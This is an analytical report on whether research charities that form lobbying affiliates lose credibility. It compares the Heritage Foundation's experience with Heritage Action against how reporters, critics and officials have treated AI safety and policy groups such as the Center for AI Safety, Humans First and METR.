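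An episode from the 1980s shows that members' advocacy can create distrust of an institution, or the fear of it, even when the advocacy is formally separate from the institution. Frank Press, a former White House science adviser, was president of the National Academy of Sciences when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. About 60 percent of the academy's members signed a scientists' petition against the plan. The academy never studied the proposal. Press told Pielke in 2006 that politicians would have dismissed even a balanced committee's report, because the academy seemed to have already taken a position.

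The members had signed as individuals, so the academy could truthfully have said that it had no view, but Press thought this wouldn't help. The head of a major scientific institution gave up an important study because he expected politicians to ignore the distinction between its members' views and its own. The account can't show how Congress would have reacted, because it is one man's recollection and the report was never written.

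Thürmer and colleagues suggest that scientists who want to be activists could present themselves as private citizens rather than experts when they protest, but they did not test whether this works. Forming an affiliate applies the same idea to an organization. Justice Breyer's view that audiences will treat look-alike affiliates as one speaker has not been tested for research groups either.

### The Heritage Foundation and Heritage Action

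The Heritage Foundation was an advocate from the start, not an honest broker. Edwin Feulner, its longtime president, liked to tell new staff that he and Paul Weyrich had the idea for it in 1971, when both were congressional aides. The Senate had just voted down a supersonic passenger plane. Two days later, the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank, delivered a favorable study of the plane, which it had held back so that nobody would think it was trying to influence the vote. Feulner and Weyrich wanted a think tank that would influence votes. According to The New Republic's *A 31-Year-Old Is Tearing Apart the Heritage Foundation* (2013), Heritage wrote short papers that members of Congress could read on their way to the floor.

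Even so, Heritage's managers tried to keep research apart from outright lobbying. A longtime Heritage scholar told the magazine that they rejected every proposal for a political arm because it "would undermine the status of our research." They changed their minds during the fight over President Obama's health care law. In April 2010 Feulner announced a political arm, Heritage Action, with 28-year-old Michael Needham as its chief executive. Many staff feared for the foundation's scholarly reputation from the start, but they had only days to object.

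Heritage Action recruited volunteers in nearly every congressional district and had them pressure their representatives. It also graded Republicans on their votes, so strictly that House Republicans averaged 66 percent in 2013. That summer it provoked a dispute over the farm bill, which combined agricultural programs with food stamps. Heritage Action urged Republicans to split the bill, but when they did, it still told them to vote against the farm half.

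Representative Mick Mulvaney of South Carolina was angry that the group was marking Republicans down for doing what Heritage had recommended a month before, and he recruited colleagues to punish it. In July, Steve Scalise, who chaired the Republican Study Committee of 172 conservative House members, told Heritage officials that the foundation's employees could no longer attend the committee's weekly meetings. They had attended for decades, and Feulner had been the committee's first executive director.

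These details come from a *National Journal* article. The agricultural newsletter The Hagstrom Report summarized it the same day under the headline *Republican Study Committee bans Heritage Action over farm bill actions* (2013). The headline names Heritage Action, the affiliate, but according to the article, the committee barred employees of the Heritage Foundation. The newsletter conflated the two organizations, much as the committee had.

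The New Republic reported wider effects. A former Heritage employee said congressional offices had refused to meet the foundation's government relations staff because of what Heritage Action had done the day before. A Republican congressional aide said that research staff for many House members were looking elsewhere for information. Most of the magazine's sources were anonymous and plainly disliked Needham, so the scale of the damage is uncertain. But the ban is well documented, and Mulvaney gave his reasons under his own name.

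Heritage and its affiliate were separate legal entities, and at first Needham's team at the affiliate worked in a townhouse down the street. The separate building seems to have made matters worse, because the foundation's managers couldn't easily supervise a group that was using the Heritage name. They eventually moved the team into headquarters to watch it more closely. The foundation might have attracted less blame if the affiliate had used a different name. Because the affiliate shared its name and had little supervision, people held the foundation's analysts responsible for decisions they had not made.

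### Other explanations for the ban

The foundation's own leadership also changed in April 2013, when Feulner retired and Jim DeMint, a former senator known for backing hard-line candidates, replaced him. The New Republic reported that DeMint's managers began checking research papers for political conformity. They stopped a paper that defended the legality of the National Security Agency's surveillance, and the Brookings Institution then published it. They also blocked papers on how to implement the health care law, because Heritage's official strategy was to defund it. If congressional staff noticed, they had good reason to trust the foundation's research less, regardless of what Heritage Action was doing.

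The timing makes DeMint a poor explanation for the ban. Scalise imposed it about three months after Feulner retired, because of a dispute over how Heritage Action had treated a vote. Heritage staff had begun leaving roughly a year and a half after Needham took charge of Heritage Action, well before DeMint arrived. DeMint's nine-city tour against the health care law took place in August, after the ban. As part of that later fight, Heritage Action also spent half a million dollars on online ads, which The Atlantic reported were aimed at 100 House Republicans who hadn't joined the campaign against the law.

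DeMint's influence more plausibly explains why the damage continued. The Patriot Post's *RSC vs. Heritage Foundation*, a critical piece on a conservative site, complained that the foundation's website, as well as Heritage Action's, was promoting the campaign. By then, lawmakers who blamed the foundation may not have been confusing it with its affiliate. A Heritage scholar described DeMint's appointment as a decision to "double down on the political model", so the change of leadership resulted partly from the same choice that had created Heritage Action.

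Alternatively, the committee may mainly have wanted to keep its discussions private. In December 2013 it fired its executive director, Paul Teller, for allegedly leaking private conversations to outside political groups over several years, according to Rogers (2013), in *Tea Party Groups Seek Vengeance For Fired Staffer*. Heritage Action defended Teller as a hero of the movement in a statement on its website, *Conservative Leaders Respond to Attacks on Conservatives on Capitol Hill*. Members who suspected leaks in July would have had a reason to remove any outsider from the room. But Mulvaney did not mention leaks in his account, so they are at most a secondary cause.

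Mulvaney's complaint also limits what the case can show about lobbying in general. He objected that Heritage Action was inconsistent and was penalizing its own allies. An affiliate that made consistent requests and didn't grade legislators might not have caused such a breach.

Some critics denied that Heritage had much scholarly standing to lose. David Callahan argued in *The Atlantic's Weird Nostalgia for Heritage's Early Years* that policy experts had spent decades debunking Heritage's biased research. The Nation's *The Heritage Foundation and Me* also scorned the idea that Heritage had once been a serious institution. From the other side, RedState's *The Atlantic's Heritage Hit Job Relies on an Obama Voter* (2013) questioned the motives of Mickey Edwards, a founding trustee who said the new approach was destroying the foundation's credibility.

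If Callahan is right, the Heritage Foundation lost the goodwill of its political allies but had no reputation for neutrality to lose. That is still a serious loss for a think tank whose purpose is to influence votes. But the case is then less relevant to an AI research group that wants both parties to regard its work as impartial, because such a group would be risking its reputation for neutrality.

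### What happened afterwards

Lawmakers continued to hold the foundation responsible for its affiliate. In January 2015, several House Republicans confronted DeMint at a closed meeting, mostly about Heritage Action's scorecard, according to Political Wire's *GOP Lawmakers Confront Heritage Over Ratings* (2015). DeMint ran the foundation, not Heritage Action, but the lawmakers evidently thought he could do something about the scorecard.

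The breach with the Republican Study Committee did not last. In March 2018 the Washington Examiner reported that the committee was about to make Dan Ziegler, a Heritage Action employee, its executive director. In June 2026 the committee invited representatives of the Heritage Foundation and the head of the Congressional Budget Office to discuss ways to reduce the deficit, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Group Convenes Budget Experts on Third Reconciliation Bill* (2026). Heritage regained its access without giving up Heritage Action. But the Republican Party had changed a good deal in the meantime, so it is hard to tell whether lawmakers forgave Heritage or came to agree with it.

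Heritage also kept its influence. Deseret News' *Conservative movement is having an identity crisis after Heritage fallout* (2026) describes it as the most influential think tank in Washington from Reagan's time to Trump's. Its recent crisis began inside the foundation, where staff leaked a video of a two-hour meeting, so problems outside the affiliate can also damage a think tank's reputation.

### The Center for American Progress

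The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has a 501(c)(4) called the Center for American Progress Action Fund. The evidence about how the two groups' reputation developed is thinner than for Heritage, but it suggests a different risk. Heritage staff had long mocked the center as a political operation pretending to be a think tank. The center then beat them in Congress in the health care fight of 2009 and 2010, which helped persuade Heritage to form its own political arm.

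The center evidently worked effectively with lawmakers on its own side despite opponents' contempt for its research. This matches the experiments, in which people who agreed with an advocate's politics seldom penalized the advocate. This case is weak evidence about the affiliate, though. The New Republic's account, told from Heritage's point of view, refers only to the center and doesn't separate its work from the Action Fund's. Heritage staff might also have thought the center partisan even if it had never formed a 501(c)(4).

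Both of these organizations openly favored one side before they had significant affiliates. A fairer test of separation would be a research group that both parties trusted, and that kept their trust for years after forming a lobbying affiliate. Such a case is hard to find in the public record, partly because reporters have little reason to write about an affiliate that causes no trouble. Heritage's case is well documented because it went badly, so it shows that an affiliate can damage a research organization but not how often this happens.

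## Do reporters, critics and officials treat paired AI groups as separate?

Hostile reporters and officials mostly do not treat paired AI groups as separate. Since 2023 they have identified AI policy groups by their funders, founders and staff, and seldom mentioned tax status. They attack charities that have no lobbying arm in much the same terms as the Center for AI Safety, which has one. But their articles and letters are poor evidence of what congressional staff think, and some officials have kept working with the groups that critics call compromised.

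### Politico and the Open Philanthropy fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow.

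Most of the evidence concerned money and personal ties. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring and Georgetown's CSET $97 million since 2019. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Politico also linked Open Philanthropy to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members fear AI could cause human extinction.

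Two of the main critics, the computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, wanted Congress to deal with present harms such as biased software. They were therefore competing with the network for lawmakers' attention, which Venkatasubramanian said was very limited. The ethics specialists whom Politico quoted had less at stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where the money came from, and that using a separate legal entity made the arrangement look worse.

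Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the institute was now independent, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Without that figure, outsiders could not judge how independent Horizon was. RAND and CSET addressed a different issue, saying that no funder controlled their research.

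In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He tried to separate himself from his employer by marking the plan "not a RAND report", and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished. Politico still presented the episode as part of RAND's ties to the network.

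Politico did not accuse any of these organizations of breaking lobbying rules or hiding behind a 501(c)(4). Within days, Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", a charge that a charity could not have rebutted with its lobbying records.

### Gladstone AI and the super PAC

Gladstone AI is a consulting firm, not a charity. In 2024 it released a report on the national security risks of advanced AI, for which the State Department had paid $250,000. The same day, Mark Beall, one of the report's three authors and until recently the firm's chief executive, launched a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety.

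The reporter who covered the super PAC's launch for VentureBeat had no obvious stake in the dispute and found the timing strange. Gladstone's co-founder Jeremie Harris replied that the State Department had asked the firm to be "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". He said Beall ran the super PAC independently and Gladstone had no part in its timing. But Beall himself connected the two when, after praising Gladstone's paper, he said that "now, the real work begins" and called on Congress to pass a first law.

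Nothing contradicts Harris's account. The super PAC and the firm had different names, and Beall had left Gladstone before the launch, so they were more separate than most paired organizations. A shared author and a shared date were still enough to raise suspicion. The word "neutral" was also open to challenge, because the report recommended a plan of action. In Pielke's terms, recommending a plan is closer to issue advocacy than to honest brokering, whoever paid for the report.

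Other critics ignored the super PAC and criticized the authors' beliefs. One pointed out that another co-author had once called a well-known thought experiment about a runaway AI "very deep and interesting".

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Unlike a reporter, a company in a lawsuit can demand documents from outside groups. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). It issued the subpoenas as part of its defense against Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from changing its nonprofit structure. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* lists recipients including Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, and the San Francisco Foundation, a grantmaker.

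The best-known recipient of OpenAI's subpoenas was Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had thanked California senators on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin personally. In a post that thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena at dinnertime. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI companies that Encode had supported.

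OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said it was standard procedure for a sheriff to deliver subpoenas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. His explanation would justify asking whether Musk had funded a group. It is less convincing as a reason to ask for messages about a state bill, which OpenAI had an interest in because it would regulate the company.

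OpenAI does not seem to have chosen its targets by tax status, since the list included both a grantmaker and campaign groups. It wanted to know who was funding its critics and whom they were talking to. A charity that shares staff and email accounts with its lobbying affiliate should expect the same questions, and a court might well make it produce messages its analysts wrote while working for the affiliate.

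### Humans First

The Humans First dispute is the only one of these cases in which a critic made an issue of a companion lobbying organization. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a 2026 article in The Dossier, the publisher Jordan Schachtel charged that effective altruists had built a fake grassroots movement to sell AI regulation to conservatives. He wrote that two Center for AI Safety employees, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, had incorporated Humans First in California and added a "companion lobbying entity" two months later. The Dossier strongly opposes AI regulation, which it regards as a form of censorship.

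Other sources confirm that Humans First began at the Center for AI Safety. At a New York town hall in March 2026, an organizer told a Spitfire News reporter that the Center had incubated the group but that it had since become independent. The group's website said it had applied for 501(c)(3) status. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) also describes it as a spinoff of the Center. The Effective Altruism Forum post on AI safety donations lists both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) for Humans First, which fits the claim about a lobbying body. The names of the two incorporators and the two-month interval come from The Dossier.

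Three of The Dossier's other claims are weaker:

- **Secrecy.** Humans First did not advertise its origins, but its organizer disclosed them when a reporter asked.
- **Recruitment.** The Dossier suggests that the Future of Life Institute helped make Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, a co-founder. The Verge confirms that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, invited people to a meeting that produced a joint declaration on AI. It calls Allen a senior fellow at Humans First, but this doesn't show that the institute had any role in founding the group.
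- **Censorship.** The Dossier quotes no Humans First proposal to control what AI systems may say. The Florida bill that the group supported would have stopped children from opening accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's permission.

The funding is harder to trace. The Dossier reports that Moskovitz's foundation gave the Center for AI Safety more than $12 million, and Politico had earlier reported a grant of $5.2 million in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes Humans First as an outgrowth of a Center project and says "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy, but "its" could refer to either organization. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who became chair of Humans First in April, said that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for several years and that her group had taken nothing from him. Both accounts could be true, and the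 Center could also have used old grants to start a new project.

The Dossier tries to show that the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, was secretly pushing legislation. It discusses employees, donors and a newer organization with a different name, but never mentions the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, although this registered lobbying affiliate had existed since 2023 and could have served as evidence.

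The different name made the accusation more damaging. The critic took the unrelated name and separate leaders as proof of a disguise, though they would normally suggest that a charity wants to keep its research apart from its advocacy. The Heritage Foundation had the opposite problem. Heritage Action shared its name, and lawmakers blamed the foundation for what Heritage Action did. A charity can avoid some of that blame by giving its affiliate a new name, but only if it announces the connection before somebody else does.

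Kremer's defense was that the Center had spun the group out before she joined. She had been its director of conservative coalitions in March, but by then the organizer was already describing it as independent. Some conservatives were satisfied, or didn't care. Axios reported in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) that more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter in May urging him to require government approval of dangerous AI systems before release. Their signatures are better evidence than any statement of support, because signing risked annoying a White House wary of regulation. But the signers were probably relying on Kremer's record with Trump rather than on a corporate filing.

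By August, conservative outlets were disavowing Humans First, and a source familiar with the administration said no one in the group had any influence in the White House, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). The group's spokesperson, Chris Barron, replied that its leaders had supported Trump from the beginning. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* credits pressure from Trump's base with forcing changes to White House AI policy. It also quotes the investor David Sacks dismissing Humans First in words identical to a phrase in The Dossier's article, so either Sacks borrowed the phrase or Raw Story misattributed it. In October, Gold's *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026) introduced the organization simply as "conservative-led".

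### The attacks of September 2026

By September 2026 several Trump administration officials had attacked effective altruism by name. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes these attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it turns into legislation. Two critical articles about supposedly independent experts also appeared that September.

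On September 17 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published an investigation by Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The quotation marks around "independent" imply that the groups are not, and the summary bases this charge on who backs them. The same outlet had already examined the Tarbell Center, even though it has no lobbying affiliate and, as a journalism fellowship, no reason to form one. Tarbell pays for journalists to cover AI in other newsrooms and receives some of its money from the Future of Life Institute. In the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that neither the center nor its donors had any control over what the fellows wrote.

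Four days later the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it sees as censorship, criticized METR, the model-testing charity, in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The foundation objected that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, that METR works with RAND, and that Anthropic favors METR as an evaluator. It added that RAND gets more than half its funding from the federal government.

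Some of these facts support the conclusion better than others. An executive's opinion about immigration has no bearing on whether a test of an AI model is accurate. RAND's federal contracts could just as easily mean that agencies under administrations of both parties have found its work useful. The tie to Anthropic deserves more attention, because METR depends on AI companies for access to their models, and a 501(c)(4) would not change that.

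In November, just before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety signed and promoted a public statement against the company, headlined *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). A front for Anthropic would be unlikely to do this at that time, so the statement is evidence against the broader suspicion that AI safety groups serve the company, though one statement can't clear every group.

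### Representative Gooden's letter

Some scrutiny that seems aimed at AI safety groups concerns other organizations. On July 21, 2026, six Republican House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on American AI policy. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), names the network of Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, but no AI safety group or paired organization.

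The signers relied mainly on two Bitcoin Policy Institute reports about opposition to data centers and other AI infrastructure. They also cited OpenAI's published account of influence operations linked to China. Both sources had an interest in the subject, since bitcoin miners and AI companies need data centers and cheap power.

The signers did ask whether anyone is using "existing non-profit structures" to obscure foreign influence, and whether groups that lobby or campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. That wording could cover many organizations the letter doesn't name. But the signers were worried about money from hostile governments, and did not ask whether charities had exceeded their lobbying limits, which is a matter for the IRS. A group such as Americans for Responsible Innovation can answer simply that it refuses foreign money. A group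 that wants tighter export controls on AI chips can point out that the signers themselves complained that Chinese and Russian state media oppose such controls.

### Does a lobbying affiliate make a group a target?

| Case | Who made the charge, and their interest | Links they cited | Role of a lobbying affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy fellows, 2023 | A Politico reporter, quoting ethics specialists and academics with rival priorities | Funder, staff, personal ties | None |
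| Gladstone AI, 2024 | A VentureBeat reporter with no obvious stake | A shared author, timing | None, though the author had founded a super PAC |
| Subpoenas, 2025 | OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit and faced regulation | Funders, contacts, possible ties to competitors | None |
| Humans First, 2026 | The Dossier, an opponent of AI regulation | Founders, funder, recruits | A brief mention |
| "Independent" groups, 2026 | Crozier, for a conservative outlet | Backers | None in the article's summary |
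| METR, 2026 | Foundation for Freedom Online, a campaign group | Executive's views, partner, favored by Anthropic | None |
| Gooden letter, 2026 | Six Republican House members | Foreign money | None, and no AI safety group named |

Critics outside these cases sort groups in the same way. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained in 2025 of an "AI safety industrial complex" (Fortune, 2025). *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, which supports Trump's agenda, lists the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute among "front groups, captive think tanks, and fiscal sponsors". *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, distinguishes political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups, but treats them all as parts of a single network.

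People with different loyalties judge AI groups by their funding, so politics doesn't fully explain the habit. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* traced payments from Build American AI, an industry-funded 501(c)(4), to the consultancy that had created it. The article also reports that Build American AI's Nathan Leamer responded by listing Transformer's own funders. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide with no apparent bias against AI safety, also classifies groups by their beliefs and funders. *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a center-right think tank that advised Anthropic on elections came under suspicion because some of its donors lean left.

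RAND, CSET, METR and Horizon drew criticism without having a lobbying affiliate, so a group can become a target without one. We can't tell from these cases whether an affiliate raises the risk. Few AI policy groups are paired, so most targets would be unpaired even if critics ignored legal form. If one group in ten had an affiliate, for example, about a tenth of the targets would have one too. Showing that an affiliate attracts or deflects criticism would require a list of all the groups, including those that nobody has attacked.

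At least one news report shows clear signs of confusing the two groups in a pair. The Spitfire News report says Politico found that "the CAIS", meaning the Center for AI Safety, was spending heavily to lobby Congress. The Center's affiliate, the Action Fund, almost certainly did that lobbying. The Spitfire News reporter was curious and fairly sympathetic, and had asked the organizers directly about their funding, but still attributed the affiliate's work to the charity.

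### Evidence of continued trust

The congressional offices in Politico's story defended their fellows. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said that the office's fellow always worked under senior staff and that the senator made the decisions. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow full time, which is stronger evidence of support than a press statement because the committee had to pay for it. But that fellow had worked mostly on a law about computer chips and research, not on AI regulation.

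Congress also kept listening to RAND and CSET. In September 2023 Alstott and CSET's director both testified to a Senate panel about AI's long-term risks, and Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, said the testimony had made him more afraid of AI. Scrutiny of CSET has continued. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined how one of its researchers moved into government while Georgetown kept paying his salary, with reimbursement from the government. Both cases show that a research group can keep an audience despite a controversial funder, but they aren't evidence that separation helped, because neither institution has a lobbying affiliate.

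The Future of Life Institute campaigns openly and has still gained an official's trust. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The institute says that a month later Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI. DeSantis wanted to regulate AI himself, so he had little reason to hold the campaign against it. This is consistent with the experiments on advocacy, which found that people seldom penalize advocates they agree with.

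The same caution applies to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of Tegmark's meeting. Its endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America, alongside AI safety groups such as ControlAI. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, told The Verge that the union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it. That is good evidence that organizations with very different politics will cooperate with AI safety groups. But a union can endorse a shared position without regarding its partner's research as impartial.

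There is less evidence about actual pairs. The Institute for Progress works with federal agencies and congressional staff even though it has a lobbying affiliate, but this is an easy test because the affiliate focuses on immigration. The Center for AI Safety is a harder test. In June 2026 it announced a Frontier Security Institute to connect AI developers with national security agencies, and chose a former adviser to the secretary of defense to lead it, according to the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). A charity with a well-known lobbying affiliate could evidently recruit someone with that background. It is less certain that the agencies will use the institute's work, especially now that senior Pentagon officials have denounced effective altruism. A contract between an agency and the institute would be much better evidence of trust than the appointment.

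Some lawmakers seem to judge the argument more than the people making it. In Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said he would need to know what specific harm a law on advanced AI was meant to prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, called licensing "the wrong path". Neither objected to the advocates' funders in those remarks, though Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, who had their own reasons to oppose licensing. By contrast, in The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, an administration official said AI was controversial only because of how people were pushing for it and "where those people come from".

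### Why hostile articles are a biased sample

Reporters write about a charity's connections when those connections look suspicious. They have no reason to write about a legislative aide who knows about the Action Fund and still finds a Center for AI Safety report useful. Counting hostile articles therefore overstates how often readers treat the two organizations as one. Counting friendly officials understates it, because groups publicize their partnerships but not the offices that stopped responding to them.

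Committee records would be less biased. Researchers could count how often members of each party invited a charity's experts to testify, or cited its work, before and after its affiliate started lobbying. A fall in invitations from only one party would suggest that the lobbying had reduced that party's trust in the charity. The three best-documented AI pairs are badly suited to this test because none has a long record as a research group alone. An established institute that added a lobbying affiliate now would be a better case.
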